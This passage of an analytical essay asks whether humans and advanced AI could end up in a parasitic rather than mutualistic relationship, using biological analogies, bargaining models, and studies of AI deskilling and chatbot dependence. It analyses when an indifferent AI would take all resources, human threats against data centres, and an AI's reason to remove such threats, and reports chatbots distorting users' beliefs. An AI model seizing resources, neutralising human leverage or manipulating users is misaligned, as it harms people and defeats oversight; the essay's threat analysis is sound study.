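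Even biologists do not always use the same baseline. Sørensen and colleagues call the final state a mutualism because the captured victim does better than a free one living near a host. But the captured victim does worse than it would in a world without the host, so by that baseline the relationship is parasitism.

An important objection is that δ may be zero. If an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what humans have, a failed negotiation would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. The disagreement point would then equal the baseline, and humans would refuse any share below 20%. Mohseni accepts this but replies that an AI whose goals can always use more resources will want the ones humans hold. Much of the fear of peaceful parasitism depends on whether future machines will have such goals, which is an open question.

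### Other things to compare with

Mohseni compares the deal with the world before AI because people who hope for mutualism say that AI will make humans better off, and he is testing that claim. He does not claim that this comparison is the right moral standard.

Using the world before AI as the baseline requires no forecasting, because we can look up how much people ate or how long they lived in 2015. By this standard, an arrangement is parasitic if the machines or their owners gain while people end up with less than they had before, as in the deal for a tenth.

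But the standard is low, because humans can meet it with a smaller share as productivity rises. The definition of parasitism also requires a comparison with a world *without* AI, and the past is only a substitute for that. By 2100 that world might have cured many diseases through ordinary research, which would make the past too easy to beat, or suffered a disaster that AI would have prevented, which would make it too hard.

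A world with slower AI is closer to the choice people face, since nobody can now choose a world in which AI was never invented. In one of Mohseni's examples, people can stop development when productivity has tripled and an AI that cares a good deal about them leaves them all the resources, which gives them a payoff of about 0.95. If they continue, productivity reaches ten times its original level, and they need 30% of the resources to do as well as if they had stopped, but only 10% to do as well as before AI. With 20%, they would be better off than before AI but could rightly regret not stopping.

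An arrangement fails this standard if people rushed into it and could have had it on better terms. But the slower world may never have been possible, because one country can stop while another continues. It would also have had victims, such as patients who died waiting for a treatment that faster AI would have found. And because the slower world still contains AI, falling short of it means that continuing was a mistake, at least for the humans who lost by it, but does not make the relationship parasitic in the strict sense.

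Neither comparison includes how much the other side gets. If s is 5 and humans hold 21% of the resources, they are slightly better off than before, and the AI has the other 79%. The entry on exploitation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain. Anyone who thinks the second kind is still wrong needs a standard of fair division.

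The economist John Roemer proposed one. One of its conditions, according to *Notes to Exploitation* (Zwolinski and Wertheimer 2016), is that the exploited group would be better off if it withdrew with its per-capita share of society's transferable (alienable) property. In the town of 100, suppose this time that machines raise the income of the 95 people without machines from 10 to 11, while the five owners get 150 each. Everyone has gained, yet the 95 meet Roemer's condition. Total income is now 1,795, so if income is proportional to machines held, they could leave with an equal share of the machines and have about 18 each. The condition becomes strange if machines also count as members of society, because a company could then shrink everyone else's equal share by making a billion copies of a model.

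Bargaining theory has its own fairness rules, but they need a starting point from which to measure gains. The mathematician John Nash's rule picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose s is still 5 and δ is 0.5, and the AI again needs humans for half its output and cares nothing for them. The rule then gives humans about 24% of the resources if gains are measured from the disagreement point, and about 33% if they are measured from the no-interaction baseline. The possibility of conflict reduces humans' share by about a quarter even if no conflict occurs, so a rule that starts from the disagreement point partly rewards the ability to do harm.

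One could instead require equal gains, but that means measuring human welfare and an AI's goal output on the same scale. Mohseni's units don't provide such a scale, and it is hard to see what would.

The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In it, AI has made resources ten times as productive, and humans would lose half of what they had before AI if no agreement were reached. The last column treats a half share of resources as fair, which is one of many possibilities.

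| Human share | Human payoff | Compared with no deal | Compared with the world before AI | Compared with stopping earlier | Compared with a half share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.39 | Better | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| 20% | 0.86 | Better | Better | Worse | Worse |
| 40% | 0.98 | Better | Better | Better | Worse |

The best estimate of a world without AI seems the right baseline for deciding whether to call a relationship parasitism, because the word means that one party is worse off than it would be without the other. But a relationship can leave humans better off than that baseline and still be a bad bargain. If humans are getting a 20% share, someone negotiating for them should keep negotiating even though the arrangement counts as a mutualism.

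### Those who would not otherwise exist

People born into an arrangement have no earlier life to compare it with, and the non-identity problem makes it hard to say it harmed them. They may also judge it by what they grew up with. If the human share fell slowly over five generations, each generation might notice only a small loss.

We can instead compare how people live in 2150 with how people in 2150, possibly different people, could have lived. Suppose that s is 5 and that people today keep 60% of the resources but agree that the human share will fall to 25% after their deaths. Their own payoff is 0.95, and their grandchildren's in 2150 is 0.71. Both are above the pre-AI payoff of 0.63, so neither generation is a victim by the pre-AI test. But if the human share had stayed at 60%, the payoff in 2150 would also have been 0.95. By this comparison, the deal is parasitic on the people of 2150,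 and it benefits their grandparents as well as the machines.

It is hard to decide what people "could have had". Almost any arrangement looks parasitic compared with the best imaginable future, so the comparison is useful only with alternatives that someone could have chosen at the time. Another approach is to set a threshold and ask whether each generation lives above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* covers several ways to set one, including a sufficientarian standard, on which everyone should have enough. A threshold avoids guessing at alternative histories, but it would permit a very rich civilization to leave its descendants with just enough, and people would have to agree on how much is enough.

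The same problem arises when judging whether humans are exploiting machines. Mohseni's baseline for the AI is what it could produce without human help, and he says explicitly that it is not whether the AI would have come to exist. This baseline works for predicting a bargain, but it is less useful for deciding whether humans are exploiting a machine that has welfare, since a model built by a company would not exist if the company had not built it. If the alternative is never existing, a life barely worth living counts as a gain, and a company could work such a model without rest and still claim to be its benefactor. A farmer could say the same of a sow in a crate, if her life was just worth living. For machines with interests, as for future people, a threshold or a fair share is a better test than whether they would rather not have been made.

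## Telling beneficial dependence from harmful dependence

The fourth question, whether either side could leave and how much harm leaving would do, cannot by itself separate mutualism from parasitism, although people often take severe harm from leaving as evidence of exploitation. A person with type 1 diabetes depends on insulin for their health and would soon die without it. A heavy smoker also suffers when the cigarettes run out, even though smoking is harmful.

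### Three numbers

What separates the two cases is how well a party did before the relationship, how well it does within it, and how well it does once the partner is withdrawn. Suppose that welfare in a town scores 100 before machines arrive, 90 when people live with them, and 40 after someone switches them off. Then

cost of leaving = with − after = 90 − 40 = 50

cost of the relationship = before − with = 100 − 90 = 10

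The town has lost 10 by living with the machines. It has also become 60 worse at living without them, because people have forgotten how to do things or have closed the shops and offices that worked without machines. The 60 corresponds to what de Mazancourt and colleagues call evolved dependence. The town therefore loses 50 when the machines are switched off, and someone who saw only that loss would wrongly conclude that the machines are worth 50 to the town.

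| Before | With the partner | After withdrawal | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 130 | 100 | Benefit without dependence |
| 100 | 130 | 40 | Benefit with heavy dependence |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | Harm that people could end at once |
| 100 | 90 | 40 | Harm that is costly to end |

Even beneficial dependence carries a risk, because a partner that now provides 130 could let that slide to 50 without driving anyone away.

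The "before" number stands in for how the party would be doing now without the partner, so it can mislead if something else has changed. A patient with failing kidneys might score 100 before the illness, 70 on dialysis and 0 off it. Those numbers look like the last row of the table, but the illness caused the loss. Without dialysis the patient would be dead, so the 70 should be compared with 0, which makes dialysis a large benefit.

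The "after" number changes with time, since people can relearn skills and reopen shops. Suppose the town recovers steadily from 40 to 100 over four years. It averages 70 a year, compared with 90 if it had kept the machines, so it loses 80 in total. After that it gains 10 a year, so it needs another eight years to break even. A resident who expects to live ten more years does better if the town keeps the machines, even though they are making it worse off, while her grandchildren would do better if the town gave them up.

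### A wasp that cannot do without its bacterium

*Asobara tabida* is a wasp that lays its eggs in fruit-fly larvae. Its cells contain *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives in many insects and passes from mother to offspring. Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2001), in *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp*, tested wasps from 13 populations and found the bacterium in every one. When they killed it with antibiotics, the females could no longer produce mature eggs. The drug itself probably didn't cause this, because females of a closely related species that does not carry *Wolbachia* still made eggs after the same treatment. Treated males stayed fertile, and treated females seemed otherwise healthy.

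The bacterium gives the wasp no known benefit, yet a female without it has no offspring. Judging the bacterium only by what happens when it is removed would therefore make it look highly beneficial. A plausible history is that the wasps adapted to having bacteria in their ovaries until egg production stopped working without them. Nobody can check this directly by comparing the wasps with an uninfected population, because all 13 populations were infected, so we don't know how well the wasps reproduced before they came to depend on the bacterium.

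The wasps' dependence on *Wolbachia* also varies between populations. According to *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, the wasps carry three strains of the bacterium and need only one to make eggs. When researchers remove all three, females from a French population produce no eggs, while females from a Canadian population produce a few that abort. The two strains not needed for egg production cause matings between infected males and uninfected females to fail, which helps the bacteria spread because uninfected females have fewer offspring.

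*The evolution of mutualistic dependence*, a review of partnerships that benefit both species, finds evidence that species return to living alone more often when they depend only a little on their partners. If the same is true of people and machines, it makes sense to worry about a harmful dependence while it is still slight.

### A simulated user and a simulated machine

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, describe how a person might come to depend on a chatbot. The person can find things out directly, which takes effort, or ask the machine, which is easier but less reliable. The more they ask, the less they practise finding things out themselves, so this becomes harder and they ask more often. Each prompt also gives the machine information about the person and about surroundings it cannot observe, which makes its answers more plausible to them. The person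 can check those answers only by finding things out directly, which they are becoming less able to do.

Hu-Bolz and Stovold then simulate such a relationship as a stochastic game, in which chance partly determines how each move changes the players' situation. The three players are the user, the machine and the user's environment, each in one of two states. The user has good or poor knowledge of a task, the machine has a stronger or weaker model, and the environment is complex or simple. On each turn, the user sends a prompt and gets a reply. The user's chance of having good knowledge on the next turn depends on their present knowledge, the reply and the environment, each weighted. Over many turns, the user learns by trial and error which kind of prompt earns the highest reward.

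The simulation uses three measures from information theory to describe the results. Entropy measures how unpredictable a player's state is. Mutual information measures how much knowing one player's state tells you about the other's. Transfer entropy measures how much one player's past helps predict the other's next state, beyond what the other's own past predicts, so it can show the direction of influence.

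In one run, Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the weights so that the machine barely influenced the user and the machine's next state depended heavily on its current one. The user's state stayed unpredictable, while the machine's became more predictable. Mutual information peaked early and then fell, and transfer entropy ran mostly from the user to the machine. They call this parasitic, interpreting it as a machine that learns about the user just long enough to find a good routine and then ignores the user.

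The run shows that one-sided learning can arise from simple rules and that an observer could detect it, but it does not measure harm to the user. One-sided learning can occur without harm. For example, a doctor learns far more about a patient's body than the patient learns about the doctor's, and the patient may still be cured. With only two states, entropy also cannot distinguish an informed user from an ignorant one, because a user who has good knowledge 90% of the time and a user who has it 10% of the time both have an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

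The simulation also leaves out the most worrying possibility, which is that users become worse at finding things out directly through lack of practice. This can't happen in the model because its weights stay fixed during a run. A user whom the machine barely influences also does not depend on it. A test for harmful dependence would have to let unaided ability decline with disuse, then take the machine away to see how the user managed. Hu-Bolz and Stovold have not yet calibrated the model with real data, but they plan to do so through user studies.

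### Smartphones as parts of the mind or as parasites

The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks thinks social media has already shifted from mutualism to parasitism. In his account in Genetic Literacy Project's *What will humans be like generations from now*, the platforms began as a useful way to stay connected, but then captured so much attention that many users no longer had enough time for sleep or for other people.

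Brooks and the philosopher Rachael Brown have since made a similar argument about smartphones on ScienceAlert. They accept that phones help people find their way, keep in touch and manage illnesses such as diabetes, but argue that some of the most popular apps now serve app makers and advertisers better than they serve users. They therefore say that users and phones are like hosts and parasites "at least some of the time". Strictly speaking, the companies would be the parasites, since a phone gains nothing from being used.

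They also argue that a host must be able to detect exploitation and respond to it, and that phone users have trouble with both. Companies do not advertise the features that keep people scrolling, and users who do notice cannot just stop using their phones if their bank and government have moved services onto apps. *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, from the Australian National University, where Brown works, describes her research on "cultural fitness traps", in which a practice becomes so rewarding and so embedded in a society that individuals struggle to opt out, even if it harms them.

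One objection comes from the extended mind hypothesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. It holds that a tool can become part of someone's mind if they rely on it closely enough. *Google isn't just a search engine* (Curtis, 2018) argues that phone "addiction" is another word for this integration, and that suddenly losing one's phone is like having a lobotomy. According to Slashdot's *Dumbphone Owners Have Lost Their Minds*, Clark likens interference with his phone to brain damage.

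These comparisons describe the harm of losing the phone. *Asobara* would also suffer badly if it lost its bacterium, so the comparisons cannot show that phones do people good. The objection is stronger if we consider the phone part of its owner, as the Erewhonian thought of machines as limbs, because nobody is the victim of their own memory. But Downes (2025) quotes Brown and Brooks's reply that what a phone does reflects "at least in part, the goals and desires of the companies that produced it". A phone can therefore be part of how someone thinks and also a way for a company to influence that thinking, whereas a paper notebook only stores what its owner writes.

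Another objection is that "the smartphone" is too broad to judge as a whole. Brown herself stresses how much phones have done for people with disabilities. One person may use her phone both to monitor her blood sugar and to scroll until two in the morning, and a single judgment of the phone would mix the helpful use with the harmful one. It makes more sense to judge each use separately.

The harms are also uncertain. Brown and Brooks list poor sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders but do not quantify them, and people may turn to their phones because they are already unhappy. The price students put on switching off TikTok in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues is better evidence of harm.

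Brooks also speculates that, over a much longer period, human brains might shrink if AI took over more of the work of remembering. He says they have already shrunk over recent millennia as people shared that work with each other. Smaller brains would make birth safer for mothers and babies, and people could still do remarkable things as long as they could reach the AI. Adults can relearn a skill in months or years, but they could not regrow a larger brain in their lifetimes. Of the three numbers, "with" might rise a little while "after" fell and stayed low for many generations.

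### Evidence from people who use AI now

Few studies measure all three numbers, but one in Polish hospitals comes close. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centers that had begun using AI during colonoscopies to point out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in about 25% of the patients they examined with AI and in 22.4% of those they examined without it.

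Taken at face value, 28, 25 and 22 follow the same pattern as 100, 90 and 40. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed. The centers also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, and busier doctors may have missed more. The 25% detection rate with AI is doubtful because randomized trials have generally found that AI assistance raises detection. The fall in unaided detection from 28.4% to 22.4% is the more important finding, and it occurred among experienced doctors after only three months.

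A school experiment gives stronger evidence about cause. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without one, but 17% lower in a later exam that nobody could use it for. Another group had a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. These students did even better in practice, and in the exam they did about as well as students who had practised without a chatbot. Much of the harm therefore came from the chatbot's design, and a different design could avoid it.

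The length of the study matters when assessing companion chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. People who chose to use the chatbots more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on them and less sociable. But the experiment did not randomize how much people used them, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the average participant would have been better off without one.

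When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Some described the loss as like losing a friend. Their distress is some evidence of what withdrawal is like, but it does not show whether they were better or worse off before they started using the model.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude by how likely they were to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. One example is a user who asks the model to write every message to a partner and then sends them word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but were more common in those about relationships and other personal matters, and the risk grew over the period studied.

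Users rated these risky conversations higher than others. But when they seemed to have acted on the model's values or scripts, they rated the conversations below average, and some said they regretted acting on them. A company that trained its models on users' immediate approval could therefore unintentionally make them worse for users. The study mostly measures potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what happened to the person afterwards.

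Dependence can also arise without anyone losing a skill. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) uses game theory to study what happens when people can either check an AI's work or accept it unchecked. With the numbers from the town, two rivals get 100 each if both check. If only one checks, that one falls behind and gets 40, while the other gets 120. If neither checks, errors slip through and each gets 90. Each rival gets more by accepting the work unchecked, whatever the other does, so both end up with 90. Either would drop to 40 by checking alone, though both would get 100 if they both checked.

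Hila also suggests how this could get worse as more people join in:

value to each user = (quality of results ÷ effort) + (r × number of users)

Here r is the advantage a person gains from each additional person who works the same way. Beyond some level of adoption, quality falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. But the second term keeps growing, so people may go on delegating even as the results get worse. Hila calls this "delegation lock-in". It is not inevitable, because a stubborn minority might keep checking, or institutions might require everyone to check.

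Hila's argument is theoretical and includes no data on how common such dilemmas are. Hila also compares lock-in with careful use of AI, rather than with having no AI, so lock-in is not necessarily parasitism.

### How far this evidence reaches

These studies cover weeks or months of using fallible products. Brooks looks much further ahead in the evolutionary paper but deliberately leaves out dramatic possibilities such as human annihilation, assimilation or enslavement, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI will influence human evolution. Here’s how* (2024). None of this work can show how much harm dependence would do after a singularity.

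Some of the mechanisms would probably persist after a singularity because they depend on human psychology. Skills fade when people do not use them, and people enjoy hearing that they are right. More capable machines might strengthen both effects, the first because people have little reason to practise something a machine always does better.

It is harder to say whether the lost skill would matter. Doctors who have become worse at spotting growths put patients at risk now because the AI makes mistakes and is not always available. If machines were always available and found every growth, the lost skill would not harm patients, just as most people are not harmed by being unable to weave cloth. But losing the machines would be far worse than it is now. A Polish doctor could retrain with colleagues who have kept their skills, whereas a civilization that had depended on machines for a century might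 have nobody left who could teach the skills.

The motive for capturing attention may not carry over to machines after a singularity. Companies want users to keep scrolling because they sell advertising and subscriptions. A machine that needed nothing from people would have no reason to hold their attention. It might neglect them or compete with them for land and energy, and studies of chatbot users provide very little evidence about either risk.

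### Signs to watch for

People need to find out whether they depend too much on machines before the machines disappear. Some signs are visible early, but most of them indicate dependence more reliably than harm.

One sign of harmful dependence is that machines become harder to give up while life with them gets no better. To track the difficulty, an observer could measure how long a hospital can keep treating patients during an outage, or count how many banks still serve customers in person. These figures need to be read alongside what people get in return. Electricity would look harmful if judged only by how hard it is to give up, since each generation has found power cuts more disruptive than the last, but few people regret having it.

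Lost skills show up when people are tested without the machine, as the Polish doctors and Turkish students were. Many lost skills do not matter. The ones worth protecting are those people would need to check the machines' work or to restart essential services without them. Because a whole profession can lose skills together, it helps to keep some people working unaided for comparison.

One-sided knowledge is harder to interpret. It means that the machines, or their owners, can predict what people will do, while people cannot predict or inspect the machines. Brown, in ANU's *Smartphones*, says that exploitation by phone is "frequently covert", so a user may be unable to see it. Patients also know less than their doctors, but they can ask another doctor. One-sided knowledge is more worrying when no independent person or system can examine what the machine is doing.

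The sign most closely tied to harm is that a person keeps using a machine against their considered judgement. Researchers can ask people, at a calm moment and away from the machine, how much they want to use it, and compare the answer with how much they actually use it. A large and lasting gap suggests that the machine is serving something other than the user's goals, as does regret after following its advice.

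A small gap can be misleading, because people may have changed their goals to suit the technology they have. Hila cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who called this reverse adaptation. A town that once wanted to govern itself may now want only faster deliveries, and its people may report that the machines give them everything they ask for. To detect this, researchers would need to keep people's earlier answers and ask them why they had changed their minds.

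A town could also measure the "after" number directly by switching off its less critical machines for a few days each year, as hospitals rehearse for computer failures. A short trial would miss some of the harm of a permanent loss, because stocks of food and spare parts would last through it, and would exaggerate other harms, because people would have no time to adapt. But it would give people some practice at managing alone, and if the trials went worse each year, they would know while they could still do something about it.

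## What keeps the terms fair when one side is far stronger

A town that can manage for a while without its machines is better placed to object if the terms get worse. But objecting helps only if the stronger side has a reason to respond. It might need what the weaker side supplies, which makes the relationship an exchange. It might be bound by a law that somebody can enforce, or it might care how the weaker side fares.

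### Root bacteria, mitochondria and horses

Soybeans get much of their nitrogen from rhizobia, bacteria that live in nodules, which are small lumps on the roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Converting the gas takes energy that the bacteria could use to reproduce. Several strains usually share one plant, so a strain that converted no nitrogen could live off what the others contributed.

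In experiments published in 2003, biologists cut some rhizobia's nitrogen production to an estimated 1% of normal by replacing the air around them with argon and oxygen. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots and to single nodules. The nearly idle bacteria reproduced about half as successfully as the working ones. Within two days their nodules also had less oxygen inside, which suggests that the plant had reduced the supply. A shortage of nitrogen probably doesn't explain the lower reproduction, because even 1% of normal production would have let the bacteria quadruple their numbers during the ten days of the single-nodule experiment.

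A penalty like this, which biologists call a sanction, works because the plant controls something the bacteria need. Kiers (2006) varied how much nitrogen the bacteria could supply and found signs that the penalty grows as the supply falls. The penalty was also harsher when the plant had nitrate from another source, which suggests that plants treat idle bacteria worse when they need their bacteria less.

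Sanctions do not always appear. *Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* reports no evidence that soybeans penalized a mutant strain that could not produce nitrogen when they also carried a normal strain.

A host that no longer needs its partner may lose it. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that usually supply most of its energy, descend from bacteria that moved into other cells. In microbes that live with little oxygen, mitochondria have often shrunk and may make no energy, but the cell usually still needs them to assemble clusters of iron and sulfur for its proteins. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, is an exception. Karnkowska, Hampl and their colleagues searched its genome and found no sign of a mitochondrion. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) explains that it assembles the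 clusters elsewhere in the cell, using genes that came from bacteria.

*Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) found that two related species also lack mitochondria and dated the loss to about 100 million years ago. A more distant relative, *Paratrimastix*, has the replacement genes but still keeps a reduced mitochondrion, apparently because it helps the cell make an amino acid. The replacement therefore seems to have come well before the loss, and a partner that has lost its main job can still be kept for a smaller one.

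Such losses of mitochondria are extremely rare, as Karnkowska and Hampl stress, but most hosts still need their mitochondria, so this is limited evidence that very unequal partnerships last. Most of the mitochondrion's genes have also moved to the cell's nucleus, so the partnership continues under the host's control. Mohseni makes a similar point about domestic animals, whose owners control their breeding. If humans survived as a domesticated species, the machines would set the terms.

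*The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960. Tractors and motor vehicles had become better and cheaper, while horses were still as good at pulling plows as before. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a study from the American South in which replacing mules with tractors cut the operating cost per acre by up to half for some jobs. Nearly half of the horses and mules that left farms in 1956 became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

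The number of horses had recovered to about 9.2 million by 2003 because people enjoyed riding and keeping them. This relationship is closer to care than to the old exchange, though a riding horse still benefits its owner.

### How far exchange can go

Mohseni's model can be used to calculate when being needed stops protecting the weaker side. The payoffs are the same as before, and humans hold a share x of all resources while the AI holds the rest. The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its own goal it achieves per unit of resources. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its output it could still produce without human work, institutions and infrastructure.

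An AI that cares nothing for humans compares two outcomes. If it makes a deal, it produces κ(1 − x). If it takes everything and works alone, it produces κθ. It therefore accepts a deal only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ

Humans are better off than before AI only if their share is above x_h, the share that restores their old payoff. They also need at least x̄, the share that keeps human work and institutions going, because otherwise the AI gets nothing for what it pays. A deal that benefits both sides is possible only if

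θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

If AI has made resources five times as productive, x_h is 0.2. As long as x̄ is also at most 0.2, exchange can benefit both sides until θ reaches 0.8. If resources become ten times as productive and x̄ is at most 0.1, the limit rises to 0.9. At θ = 1, no exchange can benefit both sides, however little humans need.

Greater capability does not by itself change whether a machine gains from dealing fairly with people. If a machine becomes a thousand times as capable, the output it loses when people stop working and the output it forgoes by leaving them resources both grow a thousandfold. A brilliant AI that needs people to run its power stations may therefore have more reason to deal fairly with them than a less capable AI that can run the stations itself.

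Falling below the limit makes a good deal for humans possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the earlier case of an AI that offered humans a tenth of the resources, they needed 20% to match their old payoff but were better off accepting anything above about 7.6% than refusing. If that AI had nearly all the bargaining power and x̄ were 0.05, it would offer only about 7.6%. This holds even at θ = 0, when the AI can produce nothing without humans, because it still has no reason to offer more than it takes to get them to accept and keep working. If humans would lose 90% of their old payoff when a deal failed, instead of half, they would get only the 5% that keeps them working.

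Mohseni tested more than 16,000 combinations of values for the model's parameters. Exchange could have benefited both sides in about 62% of them, but it did so in only 37% when the AI did not care about humans. The AI's bargaining power accounted for the difference. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

Competition between AIs would help. If several of them wanted the same human workers, they would bid up the workers' share, but never above 1 − θ, because no AI would pay more than the work was worth. At θ = 0.95, that limit is 5%, which is less than the 20% humans need in the example.

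The economics writer Noah Smith has used comparative advantage to argue that people may still have plenty of well-paid work even if AI is better than them at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can design 20 parts or inspect 10, while a person can design 1 or inspect 5. The machine is better at both, but if the person spends an hour inspecting 5 parts, the machine saves half an hour and can design 10 more. The person could charge up to those 10 designs for the hour, but could have designed only 1 part alone.

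This works as long as machine time is scarce. But if the land, food and energy that support the person for that hour could run another machine instead, that machine would design 20 parts, twice the maximum value of the person's work. Mohseni points out that Smith himself recognizes this exception: if energy can be turned into computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable. Comparative advantage shows that human work adds something, so θ is below 1. For humans to stay as well off as before, what they add must also be worth more than the share they need.

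New kinds of human work might keep appearing, as they have after earlier waves of automation, and θ might then never reach the limit. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, similarly hopes that people will always care more about other people than about machines. That could keep humans buying from each other, but it would not give an AI a reason to leave them the land and energy they need for that trade.

Another argument for optimism comes from evolution, where powerful species often tolerate weaker ones that are useful to them. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away, and people look after bees because bees pollinate crops. A very capable AI would be better than any animal at finding useful partnerships and discussing them with its partners. It might pay people to hunt for a rare orchid instead of building robots to do it.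 Even if it had no use for humans now, it might keep them in case they became useful later.

But an AI that was good at finding uses for people would probably also be good at finding substitutes for them. Keeping an option open can also take few resources. A seed bank does not need a whole field of each plant, and an AI that wanted to preserve what humans might one day offer would not need eight billion of them living well. Americans never stopped using horses entirely, but the number of horses still fell by almost nine-tenths. The argument therefore gives an AI some reason not to exterminate humans, but a much weaker reason to keep them as well off as they were.

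### Who can charge for what machines need

Even when AI badly needs something from people, the people who supply it may gain nothing. Suppose two countries can each make all the chips an AI needs. Each country had a payoff of 0.632 before AI and would get 0.316 without a deal. If one asks for 0.6, the other can ask for 0.55 and win the contract. They keep undercutting each other until neither can get more than 0.316. Mohseni proves that this happens among any number of identical suppliers, however much the AI depends on what they sell. The same applies to workers who can replace one another.

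Suppliers avoid this by acting together, or by controlling something nobody else can provide. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of people control everything the AI needs from humans. They stay better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. The other 95% depend on its care at much lower values of θ. To stay better off than before AI, they need its alignment, α, to be about 0.81 when θ is 0.5 and 0.96 when θ is 0.9.

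The size of this gap comes from two assumptions: the majority has less bargaining power than the elite, and it would lose 80% of its old payoff if no agreement were reached, while the elite would lose 20%. If the majority had the elite's values for both, it would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. The assumptions are plausible if most people are easy to replace.

A policy that kept chips and data centers under human control could therefore succeed while most humans became worse off, because their welfare would depend on how the people in control treated them. Governments that live on oil revenue are a precedent. They depend little on taxes, so they tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

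### How much AI depends on people now

AI today depends on people for almost everything outside the computer, from mining to replacing failed parts in data centers. If people stopped all this work, many data centers might keep running for days, but probably few would be running a year later. So θ depends on the period considered, and today it could be fairly high for a day and close to zero for a decade. The longer period matters more for bargaining, because an AI that stopped dealing with humans would have to manage without them indefinitely.

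The share of AI research that machines do is a poor guide to θ. Suppose models did 90% of the research at the company that makes them. If human work stopped, the company would lose the other 10% of the research, but the models would also lose their electricity, and their output would soon fall to almost nothing.

For the same reason, θ might rise suddenly. If AI needs ten kinds of work to keep going and machines can do only nine, it still cannot manage alone. When machines learn to do the tenth, θ could jump from near 0 to near 1, so anyone who planned to act when θ approached 0.8 might never see it approach.

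Chips give more leverage than electricity. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it relies on many specialized suppliers. Electricity matters just as much to a data center, but many companies and countries can provide it, so a single supplier that demanded better terms could easily lose the business. A handful of companies and governments hold the leverage from chips, and a nurse or a farmer has none of it unless those companies and governments act on their behalf.

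### The power to do harm

People who supply nothing an AI needs might still be able to hurt it, by shutting down data centers, for example, or by cutting power lines. Mohseni writes γ for the output the AI would lose in such a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce. An AI that cares nothing for humans will leave them better off than before only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose humans need 20% of resources and θ is 0.9. Their work is worth only 10% of the AI's output, less than they need. If they could also destroy 15% of it, their work and the threat would together be worth 25%, and the AI could prefer a deal that gave humans what they need.

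Once the AI is fully independent, γ alone must exceed x_h, which gets harder as the AI grows. If people can destroy 20 units of output and the AI's maximum is 50, γ is 0.4. If the maximum rises to 1,000 while people can still destroy only 20, γ falls to 0.02. People's capacity to destroy output would have to grow as fast as the AI's maximum output, or people would have to need a much smaller share.

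A deal that rests on threats alone is not a mutualism. A fully independent AI would produce more if there were no humans, so it loses from the relationship while they gain. If achieving its goals is good for it, the humans are the parasites. It would also have a good reason to remove the threat, while an AI that needed human work would have less reason to.

### Laws and rights

The economist Robin Hanson argues that whether humans and AIs accept the same law matters more than whether they share the same values. People who could no longer earn a living might then live on income from what they owned, much as retired people do. They would need no leverage as long as the law protected their property.

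Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law. Human enforcers must be able to impose large enough penalties on the AI, which brings back the problem of γ. If the enforcer is another AI, the result depends on whether that AI cares about humans. A rule built into the AI could also work, but building one is a form of alignment.

A defender of Hanson could answer that AIs might need property law to keep peace among themselves. Each would then hesitate to take from humans, in case other AIs concluded that nobody's property was safe. This is probably the best argument that law could protect humans who have no leverage. It fails if AIs can protect each other's property without protecting humans'. Human societies have often done something similar, enforcing property rights among settlers while taking land from the people already living on it.

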